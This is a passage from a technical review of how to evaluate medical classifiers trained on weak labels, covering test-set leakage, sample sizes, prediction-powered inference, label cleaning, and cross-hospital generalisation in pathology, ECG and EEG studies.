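This is most serious if the earlier training included labels. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) reports that one of the models in its comparison had trained on 20 of the 24 case folders used for testing, including the seizure labels. In pathology, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that two widely used training collections contained more than 90% of the patients in three of the four test sets it checked. One model was 3 to 8 points more accurate on questions about patients from its training data than on questions about other patients. But each comparison had only 14 to 58 questions about new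 patients, so none of the gaps is clearly different from zero. All four gaps are in the same direction, but the groups of questions overlap, so this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

Pretraining on unlabelled test cases seems less harmful. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) compares language models pretrained on the unlabelled test texts with models pretrained on other texts. Averaged across 25 tasks, their accuracy differed by less than half a point in every setting, although pretraining itself raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares models on slides from TCGA, a public cancer collection, and on slides from elsewhere. All the models had better robustness scores on the TCGA slides, by a median factor of 1.36 for those pretrained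 on TCGA and 1.26 for the others, so pretraining on TCGA explained little of the difference.

This isn't a general guarantee. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (Moscovich, 2019) showed that steps that ignore the labels, such as rescaling the data before cross-validation, can still bias the estimate in either direction. Also, a model that learns from pairs of images and reports isn't really learning from unlabelled cases, since the reports contain the same information as the weak labels.

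The safest solution is a test set that is newer than the foundation model's data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Prov-GigaPath, a pathology model that its developers pretrained on data from before March 2023 and tested on 403 patients from after that date.

### A procedure, applied to 1,000 expert labels

If the experts haven't started labelling, the developer can still decide which cases they see, and can prevent most of these problems by working in the following order.

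1. Define the intended patients. "Adults who have a chest X-ray in the emergency department" is specific enough to show which studies belong in the test set. The experts also need one written rule for what counts as disease, which they apply to every set.
2. Draw the test set before developing anything, including the labeller. It should be a random sample of the intended patients, preferably from the most recent months. If another hospital can supply cases, holding it out gives a separate check.
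3. Split by patient. Every image and report from a test patient stays out of development, even if it has only a weak label. This removes some weak cases from training, but they are cheap.
4. Keep the weak labels beside the expert labels in the validation and test sets. They show how often the labeller is wrong and on which kinds of case. A classifier that scores 0.93 against the weak labels and 0.86 against the expert labels has probably learned some of the labeller's mistakes. The developer should make this comparison on the test set only after the final choices.
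5. Choose the model and set the threshold on expert-labelled validation cases.
6. Open the test set once and report the result. If the developer then changes the model, they need new test cases.

For the hospital with 20,000 studies, a reasonable plan is to put 500 of the 1,000 expert labels in the test set and use the other 500 for development, with five-fold cross-validation. All the weak labels go to training, except those of patients in the test set or the fold being scored.

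Precision improves quickly up to about 500 test cases and slowly after that, which is the argument for using 500. At a prevalence of 10%, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of about 6.0 points with 250 test cases, 4.2 with 500 and 3.5 with 750. Going from 500 to 750 would reduce the standard error by less than a point and leave half as many cases for development.

Cross-validation suits the other 500 because the developer doesn't know in advance whether they are more useful for training or for validation. The developer can compare networks trained on weak labels alone, on expert labels alone, and on weak labels followed by expert labels, all scored on the same 500 cases. If training on the expert labels doesn't help, the developer can train on weak labels alone and use all 500 for validation, which is how Krause and colleagues used their adjudicated photographs.

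The threshold is the weak point of this plan because it comes from five networks that each trained on 400 expert cases, while the final network trains on all 500 and may give slightly different scores. The developer can check how much this is likely to matter by finding the best threshold for each fold. If the five thresholds are close together, their average should work for the final network. If they vary widely, it is safer to keep about 150 expert cases out of training and set the final threshold on those.

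Thresholds based on specificity are easier to set, because most patients are healthy. Ullah and colleagues chose thresholds that gave 90% specificity on their validation set, and the average specificity on the test set was between 91.5% and 92.7% for every model. A threshold for 90% sensitivity is less certain because, with 50 diseased patients, it depends on the five or six lowest scores among them.

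Other circumstances call for a different division. If the weak labels are nearly perfect, most of the expert labels should go to the test set. If the labeller regularly misses one kind of disease, more expert labels should go to training. If only 2% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 500 would include about ten diseased patients, too few to measure sensitivity well. The experts should then review a larger share of the cases with positive weak labels, and the developer should weight the results as described earlier.

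## How many expert-labelled cases are enough, and can weak labels help to measure performance?

The plan in the previous section gives the test set 500 expert-labelled cases. At a prevalence of 10%, about 50 of them have the disease, and only those 50 affect the measured sensitivity. If a classifier's true sensitivity is *s* and the test set has *d* diseased patients, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is

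√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*d*).

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and 50 diseased patients, the standard error is √(0.09/50), or about 0.042. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the interval is 90% plus or minus about 8 percentage points.

The formula is only approximate for so few patients. The Wilson interval, which works better for small numbers, runs from 79% to 96% when a classifier catches 45 of 50. If it catches all 50, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

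Solving the formula for *d* gives the number of diseased patients needed for a chosen margin *m*:

*d* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*².

| Margin at 90% sensitivity | Diseased patients | Random cases at 20% prevalence | Random cases at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 175 | 700 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 695 | 2,780 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 1,925 | 7,700 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 4,325 | 17,300 |

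These are averages, and a random draw of 2,780 patients at 5% prevalence will contain fewer than 139 diseased ones about half the time, so a developer who needs 139 should plan for about 3,200. Specificity is rarely hard to measure precisely. The same 2,780 patients would include about 2,640 healthy ones, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within about one percentage point.

Performance estimates are less precise when there are few positive cases. *Transformer-based structuring of free-text radiology report databases*, a 2023 paper on extracting findings from radiology reports, reports an average F1 score of 75.1% across all findings for its rule-based labeller, with an interval of 73.6% to 76.5%. For pneumothorax, which was present in fewer than 4% of cases, the F1 score was 87.8%, but the interval was about four times as wide (81.1% to 93.0%).

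### AUC, model comparisons and subgroups

The uncertainty of an AUC also depends mainly on the rarer group. For each diseased patient, take the share of healthy patients who score lower. For each healthy patient, take the share of diseased patients who score higher. In the first section's example of three diseased and two healthy patients, the diseased patients' shares are 1, 1 and 1/2, and their average is the AUC, 5/6. With *h* healthy patients, the standard error is approximately

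√(*V*₁/*d* + *V*₀/*h*),

where *V*₁ and *V*₀ are the variances of the shares among diseased and healthy patients. This follows from a formula for how much each case moves the AUC, given by Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*.

If the AUC is 0.90 and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, each variance is about 0.15². With 50 diseased and 950 healthy patients, the standard error is about 0.022, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4 points. An unlimited supply of healthy patients would reduce the standard error only to 0.021.

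Comparing two models takes fewer cases if both models read the same ones. Suppose model A has a sensitivity of 90% and model B 85%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) starts from the standard sample-size formula, which requires about 7.85 × variance/difference² cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. On separate test sets, the variance is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.2175, so each model needs 683 diseased patients. On a shared test set, patients whom both models catch or both miss don't affect the difference. If A alone catches 7% of diseased patients and B alone catches 2%, the variance is 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05², or 0.0875, so 275 diseased patients are enough for both models.

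Comparing subgroups requires different patients in each group. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% between two age groups takes 683 diseased patients in each, which at 5% prevalence means about 13,700 random patients per group. A finding of "no significant difference" with only 20 diseased patients per group is therefore very weak evidence that sensitivity is the same in both. Testing many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent subgroups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will miss the true value.

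### Why validation can use fewer cases than testing

The first section described how the best-scoring of ten equally good networks gets an inflated validation score. In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. The size of this genuine difference explains why a validation set can be smaller than a test set.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true AUCs and σ the standard deviation of the measurement error, excluding error that all candidates share. The best score among 20 candidates will be about 1.87 × √(τ² + σ²) above the average true AUC. On average, only τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. The table assumes an average true AUC of 0.80 and a τ of 0.02.

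| Size of validation set | σ | Winner's validation AUC | Winner's true AUC | Best true AUC among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.030 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.837 |
| Four times as large | 0.015 | 0.847 | 0.830 | 0.837 |
| Sixteen times as large | 0.0075 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.837 |

With the small validation set, the winning model's score is nearly five points too high, which would be a serious error in a published result. But the developer has chosen a model within two points of the best one. Developers often pick the wrong model when the candidates are nearly equal, but they lose little performance by doing so. Errors in a test-set score matter more, because they go directly into the reported result.

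Trying more models makes the inflation worse. With 1,000 models and the small validation set, the selected model's score would be about eight points too high.

Setting a threshold is the exception among validation tasks, because it depends on an absolute level of performance. If a threshold catches 45 of 50 diseased validation patients, its true sensitivity can easily be four points above or below 90%. A developer who must guarantee a certain sensitivity therefore needs about as many diseased patients for validation as for testing.

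### Prediction-powered inference

A hospital with 400 expert labels and 20,000 weak ones could measure accuracy on the 400 alone, which would give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. An estimate from the 20,000 alone would be precise, but the labeller's errors would bias it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine them. The developer first scores the classifier against the weak labels on the large set. On a smaller set with both kinds of label, they then measure how much the score changes on average when the expert label replaces the weak one. Adding this change to the first score gives the combined estimate.

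For example, a classifier agrees with the weak label on 89% of the 20,000 cases. Another 400 cases have both labels. In 12 of these (3%), the classifier is wrong according to the weak label but right according to the expert label, and in four (1%) the reverse is true. The average correction is therefore +2 percentage points, which brings the estimated accuracy to 91%.

The correction for each case is +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.04 − 0.02², or 0.0396. The standard error of the estimate combines the uncertainty of both parts:

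√(0.89 × 0.11/20,000 + 0.0396/400) ≈ 0.010.

The 400 expert labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.91 × 0.09/400), or about 0.014. To match 0.010 without weak labels, the hospital would need nearly 800 expert labels.

Using labels from a less accurate weak labeller can make the estimate less precise than ignoring them. If the expert label changes the verdict from wrong to right in 8% of cases and from right to wrong in 3%, the correction varies much more from case to case and the standard error rises to about 0.017, although the estimate is still right on average.

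Later versions of the method avoid this loss by giving the weak labels a weight, *w*:

estimate = expert score on the 400 + *w* × (weak score on the 20,000 − weak score on the 400).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the weak labels. The best weight depends on how closely the two scores agree from case to case, and the developer can estimate that agreement from the 400 cases.

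| Verdicts changed by the expert label | Expert labels alone | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to right, 1% to wrong | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.009 (*w* = 0.70) |
| 8% to right, 3% to wrong | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.013 (*w* = 0.39) |

At the best weight, the 400 doubly labelled cases are equivalent to about 1,000 expert labels in the first row and 515 in the second. Chen and colleagues show that, as a rule of thumb, the weak labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two scores. This fraction is 0.61 in the first row and 0.23 in the second.

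With very few expert labels, estimating the weight adds error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for normally distributed data that the weighted method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert labels. This threshold is 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.24 for 20.

#### When the correction can be trusted

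The method makes no assumption about why the labeller errs, so the correction includes the effect of systematic mistakes even if the classifier has learned them. It mainly requires that the doubly labelled cases represent the target patients. If experts had reviewed only cases where the classifier and the weak label disagreed, the first example's average correction would be 0.03/0.11, or +0.27, and the estimated accuracy would be 116%. A less extreme selection would give a wrong but plausible estimate. If the developer knows each case's chance of expert review, weighting the cases can correct this bias, as described earlier, and Zou and colleagues extend the method to that situation.

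The 400 cases also have to be new to both the classifier and the labeller. In a test on housing data, Song and colleagues found that reusing training cases made the confidence intervals too narrow. The method can't correct the experts' mistakes.

#### Smaller gains for rare diseases

Weak labels can improve an estimate of sensitivity much less than an estimate of accuracy, because every case contributes to accuracy. For example, the earlier labeller has error rates of 10% for positive cases and 2% for negative ones. If a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and its errors are independent of the labeller's, Zou and colleagues' formula for sensitivity gives a squared correlation of only 0.22 at 10% prevalence, although the labeller is right for 97% of patients. Adding 20,000 weak labels to 400 expert ones would then reduce the standard error of the estimated sensitivity from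 3.4 to about 3.0 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem when estimating the prevalence of melanoma, which was 1.8%, in a collection of 33,126 skin images. Detecting a change of one percentage point took 1,334 biopsy-confirmed labels by the ordinary method. Adding predictions for 10,000 more images reduced this by 3%, to 1,296, even though the best model had an AUC of 0.83. When nearly all patients are healthy, a model can rank them by risk fairly well and still explain little of the variation in who has the disease. The reduction was larger for average blood pressure, where predictions from age, weight and other basic data lowered the number of patients needed from 187 to 142.

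### Using the classifier's own scores

Semi-supervised ROC analysis uses the classifier's scores on unlabelled patients, so it doesn't need a separate weak label for each case. *ssROC* (Gao, Bonzel and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-step version. The first step uses the expert-labelled patients to estimate the chance of disease at each score, smoothing across nearby scores. The second gives every unlabelled patient the chance at their score as a fractional label. If three patients above the threshold have chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two below it have 0.4 and 0.2, the estimated sensitivity is 2.4/3.0, or 80%.

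Gao and colleagues tested this on programs that identify five diseases from the records of a Boston hospital group. For each disease, they had between 97 and 189 patients with reviewed charts and thousands without. Compared with using the reviewed patients alone, using both groups typically reduced the variance of the estimated AUC by about a third, which is equivalent to having 1.5 times as many reviews.

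Including the unlabelled patients also changed some estimates a lot. At a specificity of 90%, the estimated sensitivity for Parkinson's disease rose from 34% to 49%. The true value is unknown, so we can't tell which estimate is closer. In simulations with known true values, both methods had little bias. Like prediction-powered inference, the method that uses unlabelled patients assumes that the reviewed patients are a random sample.

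### Inferring the truth from several imperfect labels

Other methods treat the true label as unknown and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several labellers or classifiers. The classic one is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. Like many corrections for imperfect reference standards, it assumes that the labellers' errors are independent.

Assuming that labellers make independent errors can create false confidence. Suppose three labellers are each right 90% of the time, and half the patients have the disease. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time (0.729/0.730). But if all three are language models reading the same report, and every error comes from something the radiologist left out, they will all be wrong on the same cases, and a unanimous answer will be right only 90% of the time.

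Expert labels make these methods safer. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combine a few reliable labels with several classifiers' scores on unlabelled cases. Their method, SSME, estimates how the scores are distributed in each class, without assuming that the classifiers' scores are independent. It uses these distributions to estimate the probability that each unlabelled case belongs to each class, then calculates accuracy, AUC or calibration from those probabilities.

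They tested SSME with 1,000 unlabelled cases on five datasets, including Boston hospital records used to predict admission, a return to the emergency department and a critical outcome. With 20 reliable labels, its errors in estimating performance were on average about a fifth of those from the 20 labels alone. The gain was smaller for AUC, where the average error was 3.6 points. SSME's advantage over reliable labels alone also fell from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 1.6-fold with 100.

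SSME could help most with subgroups, which often have few expert labels. When classifiers predicted critical outcomes, it reduced the error in estimates of their performance by a factor of 5.3 for each sex and 2.4 for age groups. However, classifiers trained on the same weak labels may agree because they have all learned the same mistake, and a few dozen expert labels may include too few of the affected cases to reveal it. The results from the hospital tasks don't show whether this happens, because those tasks used recorded events rather than labels extracted from reports.

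Leaving out expert labels is riskier. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compares a model of this kind with prediction-powered inference in simulations. With expert labels for 10% of cases, both gave roughly unbiased estimates of prevalence, and the model's were more precise. Without expert labels, the model overestimated prevalence by 21 percentage points when the labeller's answers only weakly separated the two classes.

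### Choosing which labels to correct

If most weak labels are right, an expert who checks them at random will spend most of the time confirming them. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, instead rank cases by how likely the label is to be wrong and how easy it should be to correct. Their ranking score is

−ln(probability the model gives to the current label) − uncertainty of the model's prediction.

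The uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction, as in the third section but with natural logarithms. If a model gives an X-ray labelled "healthy" a 98% chance of disease, the first term is 3.9 and the uncertainty is 0.1, for a score of 3.8. If it gives a second X-ray with the same label a 60% chance, the score is only 0.2. The first label is probably a plain mistake, while the second X-ray may be hard to read and need several experts. Annotators start at the top of the list and label each case until one answer has a majority.

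Bernhardt and colleagues tested the ranking on 26,684 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14 that radiologists had relabelled for signs of pneumonia. About 12.6% of the starting labels were wrong. Choosing cases by model raised the share of correct labels to 90% with a third as many new annotations as choosing at random. The researchers left out the uncertainty term here because it made little difference. The experiment was a simulation using stored labels. By the paper's counts, the researchers had added more than a third of the wrong labels at random, and real systematic errors may be harder to find.

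They also cleaned the evaluation labels for a set of everyday photographs. About 40% of the labels were wrong, and the errors depended on the image. The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers.

| Evaluation labels | Co-teaching | Self-supervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| Weak labels | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| After relabelling 10% of cases | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| After relabelling 20% of cases | 55.9% | 55.3% |

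Evaluation on the weak labels ranked the classifiers in the wrong order. Relabelling 10% of cases produced a near tie, and relabelling 20% put the better classifier ahead. But the better classifier's measured accuracy was still 14 points too low, so a partly cleaned set may be good enough for choosing a model long before it is good enough for reporting performance. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning evaluation labels to an acceptable level before putting any resources into training labels.

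#### When selective relabelling biases a test set

Relabelling can also raise measured accuracy above true accuracy. In the second example of prediction-powered inference, the classifier agrees with the weak labels on 86% of cases, and its true accuracy is 91%. Suppose experts relabel every case on which the classifier and the weak label disagree. They find that the classifier was right on 8% of all cases where it had been marked wrong, so measured accuracy rises to 94%. This is too high because the classifier and the weak label make the same mistake on another 3% of cases, which experts never review and which still count as correct.

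The bias is largest when the model that selects cases is also the one being tested, but a similar model will cause some of it too. The bias can also distort comparisons, since a classifier that resembles the selecting model will have more of its apparent mistakes corrected than its rival. Bernhardt and colleagues advise training the selecting model only on the test set and never using it as a classifier. This keeps it separate from the classifier's training data but doesn't solve the problem of systematic errors, because a model trained on the test set's weak labels can learn the same mistakes as one trained on the training set's weak labels.

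A better safeguard is to have experts also check a random sample of the cases that nobody disputes. With 400 expert labels for the same example, the most precise division is about 120 disputed and 280 undisputed cases, chosen at random within each group. The developer then weights each group's result by the group's share of all cases, which is 14% for disputed cases and 86% for undisputed ones. This gives a standard error of about 0.011, compared with 0.014 for 400 cases chosen entirely at random. Although the disputed cases contain more errors, most of the labels should go to the undisputed cases because there are six times as many of them.

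Newer methods choose these proportions automatically. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) makes a case more likely to get an expert label when the cheaper predictions leave more uncertainty about it. It also chooses which of several prediction models to use on each case. In tests that included a clinical monitoring task, this could produce narrower confidence intervals than using one model, although the gain varied with the models' costs and errors and with the labelling budget.

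*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tests a method for allocating labels on CheXpert, with an enlarged heart as the target. It leaves out the uncertain cases and treats CheXpert's own labels as the costly, correct ones. The radiologists in Rafferty and Rajan's review rejected many of those labels, so the experiment can test the statistical method but can't show how many radiologists' labels it would save.

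## Do classifiers trained on mixed labels hold up at other hospitals?

Suppose a classifier trained mostly on weak labels has an AUC of 0.95 at the hospital that developed it and 0.88 at another. The AUC may be lower because the second hospital has different patients or equipment, or because its reference standard contains more errors or defines the disease differently. Another possible cause is that the classifier learned the labeller's mistakes, which nobody noticed at the first hospital because the test labels contained them too.

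Researchers can't tell from the AUC alone which of these happened, and the remedy depends on the cause. More varied training cases, for example, won't help if the test labels are wrong. In the Chinese retinal screening programme described earlier, correcting about 1.2% of the test labels removed most of the algorithm's apparent loss of sensitivity. Separating the explanations requires changing one factor at a time, which few studies do.

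### The same slides on another scanner

Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of the scanner in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*. They trained a network to find prostate cancer on biopsy slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, using only each slide's recorded diagnosis as its label. A slide contains thousands of small tiles, and these had no labels of their own. In each round of training, the network scored every tile but learned only from the highest-scoring one on each slide, since a slide with cancer must contain at least one cancerous tile and a healthy slide contains none. A second network combined the highest-scoring tiles into a score for the slide.

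The researchers split 12,132 slides by patient, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The AUC on the test set was 0.991. When they rescanned 1,274 of the 1,784 test slides on another manufacturer's scanner, the AUC fell by about three points. The tissue and the diagnoses hadn't changed, so the scanner was almost certainly responsible. The new images differed from the originals in brightness, contrast and sharpness.

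Campanella and colleagues tested their classifier on 12,727 slides that other institutions had sent to New York for a second opinion, and its AUC fell by about six points. Most of the loss was in specificity, while sensitivity remained high. Other laboratories had cut and stained the tissue, but the team scanned the slides on its own machines, so the scanner can't explain the fall. Slides sent for a second opinion also tend to be difficult, and the study doesn't show how much of the fall came from that and how much from the staining.

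The paper's best-known estimate, that pathologists could skip more than 75% of prostate slides without missing a patient with cancer, comes from the home hospital's test set. At a hospital where the network raises more false alarms, pathologists could probably skip fewer slides.

Errors in the reference standard changed the measured AUC about as much as the scanner did. Campanella and colleagues trained another network to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, and pathologists re-examined the slides it appeared to misclassify. They found 23 wrong labels among the 1,473 test slides, mostly because the scanned slide didn't contain the cancer diagnosed in that patient. Correcting these labels raised the AUC from 0.965 to 0.989. The corrected AUC is probably too high, because the pathologists didn't recheck slides where the network agreed with the label.

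### Many reported diagnoses or a few expert outlines?

Campanella and colleagues also used the lymph-node slides for a comparison with expert labels. They trained a second network on CAMELYON16, a public collection with 270 training slides on which experts had outlined the cancer, copying the approach of the team that won the CAMELYON16 competition. They then tested both networks on both test sets.

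| Training data | AUC on New York slides | AUC on CAMELYON16 slides |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,900 New York slides with reported diagnoses | 0.965 | 0.899 |
| 270 CAMELYON16 slides with expert outlines | 0.727 | 0.930 |

Each network did better than the other on slides from its own source. On slides from the other source, the network trained on expert outlines scored about 20 points lower than on its own, while the one trained on weak labels dropped by fewer than seven. Campanella and colleagues conclude that training on large, weakly labelled collections generalises better than training on small, carefully labelled ones.

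That describes the two combinations of slides and labels fairly, but it is little evidence about the labels themselves, because the slides differed too. The New York network had about 25 times as many training slides. They included slides from other institutions, frozen sections cut during surgery, and tissue from patients who had already had chemotherapy, which a small curated collection may lack. The New York test set contained the same mixture. The number of slides also matters by itself. When Campanella and colleagues trained prostate networks on sets of 100 to 8,000 slides, the validation error was still falling slightly at the largest size. Testing whether classifiers trained on weak labels hold up worse at other hospitals than those trained on expert labels would require training on the same slides twice, once with each kind of label.

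### The same slides with two sets of training labels

In *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2022) used 3,769 colon slides from hospitals in Catania, Italy, and Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Software called SKET extracted five findings, from normal tissue to cancer, from the pathology reports, and experts extracted the same findings by hand. The researchers trained one set of networks on SKET's labels and an otherwise identical set on the experts' labels. They tested both sets on new slides from the two hospitals and on images from seven public collections, one of which supplied two tests.

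| Test images | F1, software labels | F1, hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| The two training hospitals | 0.769 | 0.779 |
| GlaS | 0.717 | 0.750 |
| CRC | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| UNITOPATHO, cropped sections | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| UNITOPATHO, whole slides | 0.723 | 0.764 |
| TCGA-COAD | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| Xu | 0.677 | 0.725 |
| AIDA | 0.744 | 0.752 |
| IMP-CRC | 0.707 | 0.682 |

Networks trained on SKET's labels lost about as much performance at other hospitals as the other networks did, which suggests that SKET's mistakes were not the reason for the poor results there. The gap between the two groups was 0.010 at the training hospitals and averaged 0.011 over the eight outside tests. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs.

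SKET got at least one finding wrong on 25% of the Catania slides and 15% of the Dutch ones, and the networks trained on its labels learned some of these errors. On the Dutch slides that SKET had mislabelled, those networks had an F1 score of 0.571, compared with 0.627 for networks trained on hand labels. But the effect was too small to change the overall scores much.

The experts labelled the reports rather than the slides, so the comparison can't measure the harm from anything the original pathologists missed or left out.

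The reported results also don't show clearly how much performance these networks lost outside the training hospitals. The paper gives an accuracy of about 0.91 at those hospitals and between 0.55 and 0.88 on the public images, but the two are calculated differently. The first averages five yes-or-no answers per slide, so a slide with one wrong answer still counts as 80% right. The second counts each whole answer as right or wrong. The F1 scores are more comparable, but the tasks behind them differ. Some collections only require the network to separate cancer from healthy tissue, and the 50 TCGA-COAD slides all contain cancer, so a false alarm was impossible.

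In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) added errors to the training labels for coeliac disease, lung cancer and colon cancer. The networks' performance dropped off once more than about 10% of labels were wrong. The added errors were random and all the test slides came from the two training hospitals, so 10% isn't a safe limit for a labeller with systematic errors or for a classifier that will be used at other hospitals.

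### Brazilian heart recordings, tested in Brazil and Germany

A telehealth network in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) for 811 municipalities, mostly from primary care clinics with no cardiologist. *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro et al., 2020) trained a neural network on 2.3 million of these ECGs to detect six abnormalities of rhythm or electrical conduction.

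Their training labels combined diagnoses that a text classifier extracted from each cardiologist's report with two automatic diagnoses from an older ECG program. The researchers accepted an abnormality if it appeared in the report and at least one automatic diagnosis, and rejected it if it appeared in one automatic diagnosis and nowhere else. They settled many of the remaining conflicts with numerical rules, such as rejecting a diagnosis of sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular rhythm) if the heart rate was below 100. Medical students reviewed the remaining 34,512 recordings over several months under a cardiologist's supervision.

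Training used 98% of the recordings and validation used the other 2%, about 50,000. The test set had 827 recordings from a later period. Two cardiologists labelled each one independently, and a third resolved disagreements. The network's F1 scores ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 and matched or beat those of trainee doctors for every abnormality, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

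Ribeiro and colleagues tested their model on later recordings from the same telehealth network that supplied the training data, not on recordings from another institution. Only 13 of the test recordings showed atrial fibrillation, and the model found ten of them, so its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 92%. The researchers set each decision threshold where the F1 score on the test set was highest, which inflates the scores. The cardiologists who labelled the test set could also see measurements from the ECG program that had helped to label the training set, so the two sets of labels may share some errors.

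In *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues (2022) converted recordings from the same archive to images like those a clinic would print, and trained an image network on 90% of them. They then tested it on about 111,000 held-out recordings with the routine mixed labels, the 827 recordings with cardiologists' labels, and about 21,800 German recordings from 1989 to 1996. The table gives the AUCs, along with how well the two Brazilian cardiologists agreed in Ribeiro and colleagues' study.

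| Finding | Brazil, routine labels | Brazil, cardiologists' labels | Germany | Cardiologists' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree AV block (slow conduction to the lower chambers) | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.946 | 0.74 |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow rhythm) | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.84 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.83 |
| Sinus tachycardia | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.90 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
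| Left bundle branch block | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.96 |
| Patient's sex | 0.934 | 0.890 | 0.899 | |

The first two columns compare the same network against different reference standards. The network scored higher against the cardiologists' labels on all six diagnoses. The gain was largest for first-degree AV block, where sensitivity rose from 61% to 96% and specificity barely changed. The text classifier was also least reliable at extracting this diagnosis, with an F1 score of 0.73 against a cardiologist's reading of the reports. Many of the network's apparent misses on the routine labels were therefore probably labelling errors.

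Since the recordings differ too, the 827 might have been easier to classify. The last row is some evidence against that, because the network was worse at recognising a patient's sex on the 827 recordings than on the held-out ones. That label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the ECG, so it should be about equally reliable in both sets. Part of the drop may come from leakage, as Sangha and colleagues seem to have split the data by recording and not by patient. But leakage would have raised the scores on the held-out recordings, which makes the higher diagnostic scores on the 827 more striking.

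In Germany, the network's performance held up almost perfectly on four of the six diagnoses. It fell on AV block and bradycardia, which both depend on whether a measurement crosses a cut-off. The Brazilian rules rejected bradycardia if the heart rate was above 50. A German reader who used 60, another common cut-off, would have labelled many more recordings positive, and the network would have appeared to miss them. This could explain why its sensitivity for bradycardia was only 64% in Germany. Different equipment seems a less likely explanation, because the network recognised patients' sex about as well there as on the later Brazilian recordings. Relabelling the German recordings by the Brazilian rules would settle the question, but nobody did this.

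The network's design also affected how well it transferred. Sangha and colleagues trained another network on the raw electrical signals from the same recordings, with the same labels. Its AUC for AV block fell from 0.934 on the held-out recordings to 0.862 on the German ones, a drop twice as large as the image network's. Since both networks had the same training labels, label errors alone can't explain the larger drop.

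The image network also reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 64 printed ECGs from a rural American hospital and 0.93 on 42 ECG images found on the web. These sets contained only a handful of cases of each abnormality, so they are useful mainly for checking that the network still works on unfamiliar layouts and colours.

### Brain recordings: similar AUC, lower sensitivity

Most research on detecting abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) relies on about 3,000 recordings from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. According to *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025), software extracted the labels for these recordings from neurologists' reports, and a team of students then checked them. The labels are better described as checked weak labels than as expert labels, though papers often call them manual.

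The hospital has published many more recordings without such checks. In *Automatic Report-Based Labelling of Clinical EEGs for Classifier Training*, Western, Weber and colleagues (2021) used a text classifier to label these recordings from their reports. They kept only those with near-certain labels and selected 8,701 normal and 8,701 abnormal recordings. They trained the same kind of network on this set or on the 2,717 checked training recordings, using one minute of each recording. They tested both versions on the same 276 checked recordings, from patients in neither training set.

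| Training labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 71.0% | 90.9% | 81.8% | 0.909 |
| Automatic | 53.7% | 98.3% | 77.9% | 0.912 |

The automatic labels did not lower the network's AUC, but at the threshold the researchers used, the network trained with them missed about 22 more of the roughly 126 abnormal test recordings.

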